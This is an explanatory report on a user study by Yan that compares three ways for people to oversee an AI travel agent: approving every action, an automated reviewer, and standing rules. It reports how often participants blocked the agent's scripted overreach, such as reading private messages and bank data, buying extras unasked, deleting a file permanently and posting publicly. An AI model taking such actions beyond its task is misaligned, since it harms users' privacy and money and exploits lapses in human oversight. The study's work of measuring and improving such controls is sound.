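People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the actions and their order, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three systems allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

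The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they took time to set up, and the total saving was too small to distinguish from chance. They matched people's earlier stated preferences no better than the automated reviewer did. Participants felt equally in control with all three systems, even though one protected them less.

### Why the rules did so little

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask," which left the decision to the user. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow." Sixteen of the 35 rule writers chose "ask" for all four categories.

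The rule writers faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or 67%. They approved every kind of overreach more often than the other two groups did:

| Overreaching action | Every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
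| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts. Someone strongly opposed to the agent reading private messages could choose "never" and would then drop out of the last column. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all 245 actions, including those the rules settled, went ahead, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action.

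Yan's experiment can't show why rule writers approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, or perhaps they took a prompt to mean that the action had passed some check. The rules could hardly have helped much anyway, because so few of them decided anything. Even if the rule writers had approved prompts at the same 40% rate as people without rules, about 61% of the overreach would have been blocked, almost the same as with no rules.

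Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, and an "allow" rule would have permitted the lounge pass. More specific rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have made people more willing to choose a fixed rule. But broad categories don't fully explain the preference for "ask." All the attempts to access private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never." They couldn't know in advance what the agent would request.

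The automated reviewer referred every overreaching action to the user but left out most of the necessary ones, so 70% of its prompts were about overreach, compared with 39% when people were asked about every action. If harmless prompts were the main reason for careless approval, users with the automated reviewer should have blocked more overreach. They blocked slightly less, although that difference could easily be chance. The session may have been too short for harmless prompts to make people much more careless.

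### Recruitment, stakes and length

Yan assigned the study's first participants to groups at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone because too few people had completed that version. Only 16 of that group's 35 members came from the random assignment. Among the original 94 participants, the rule writers still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, so the extra recruits didn't create the result.

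The small size of the rule-writing group may itself be a problem. If the study assigned people evenly, chance alone would very rarely leave only 16 of 94 in one group. More people may have quit when they had to write rules, and those who stayed might have differed from those who left, for instance by being more agreeable. The large gap is still hard to dismiss, but the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one.

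Participants didn't risk real money, messages or files. They may have approved a $25 lounge pass because it cost them nothing. The lack of real stakes applied to all three groups, so it casts more doubt on the approval rates than on the difference between groups. Real stakes could also change which rules people write. For example, someone whose own bank account was involved might choose "never" more often.

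The study also counts an action as overreach even if the user is happy to approve it. For example, almost everyone allowed the call to the airport, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call, rule writers still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% for people who were asked to approve each action. Some of those approvals may also have been deliberate changes to the task rather than mistakes.

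The whole study took participants about 11 minutes. Over weeks of use, the time spent writing rules would matter less and the saving in prompts would add up. People might also improve their rules after seeing what the agent tried to do. But "ask" rules would keep producing prompts, which could lead to approval fatigue.

A real product would also have to determine which rule applies to each tool. The study with participants used categories that Yan had checked by hand, but in a separate test a model classified tools from their names and descriptions. In that test, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

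Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in a user's answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. Yan also suggests that for actions that are easy to reverse, the agent could show a short countdown and let the user cancel before it ends. Yan didn't test either idea.
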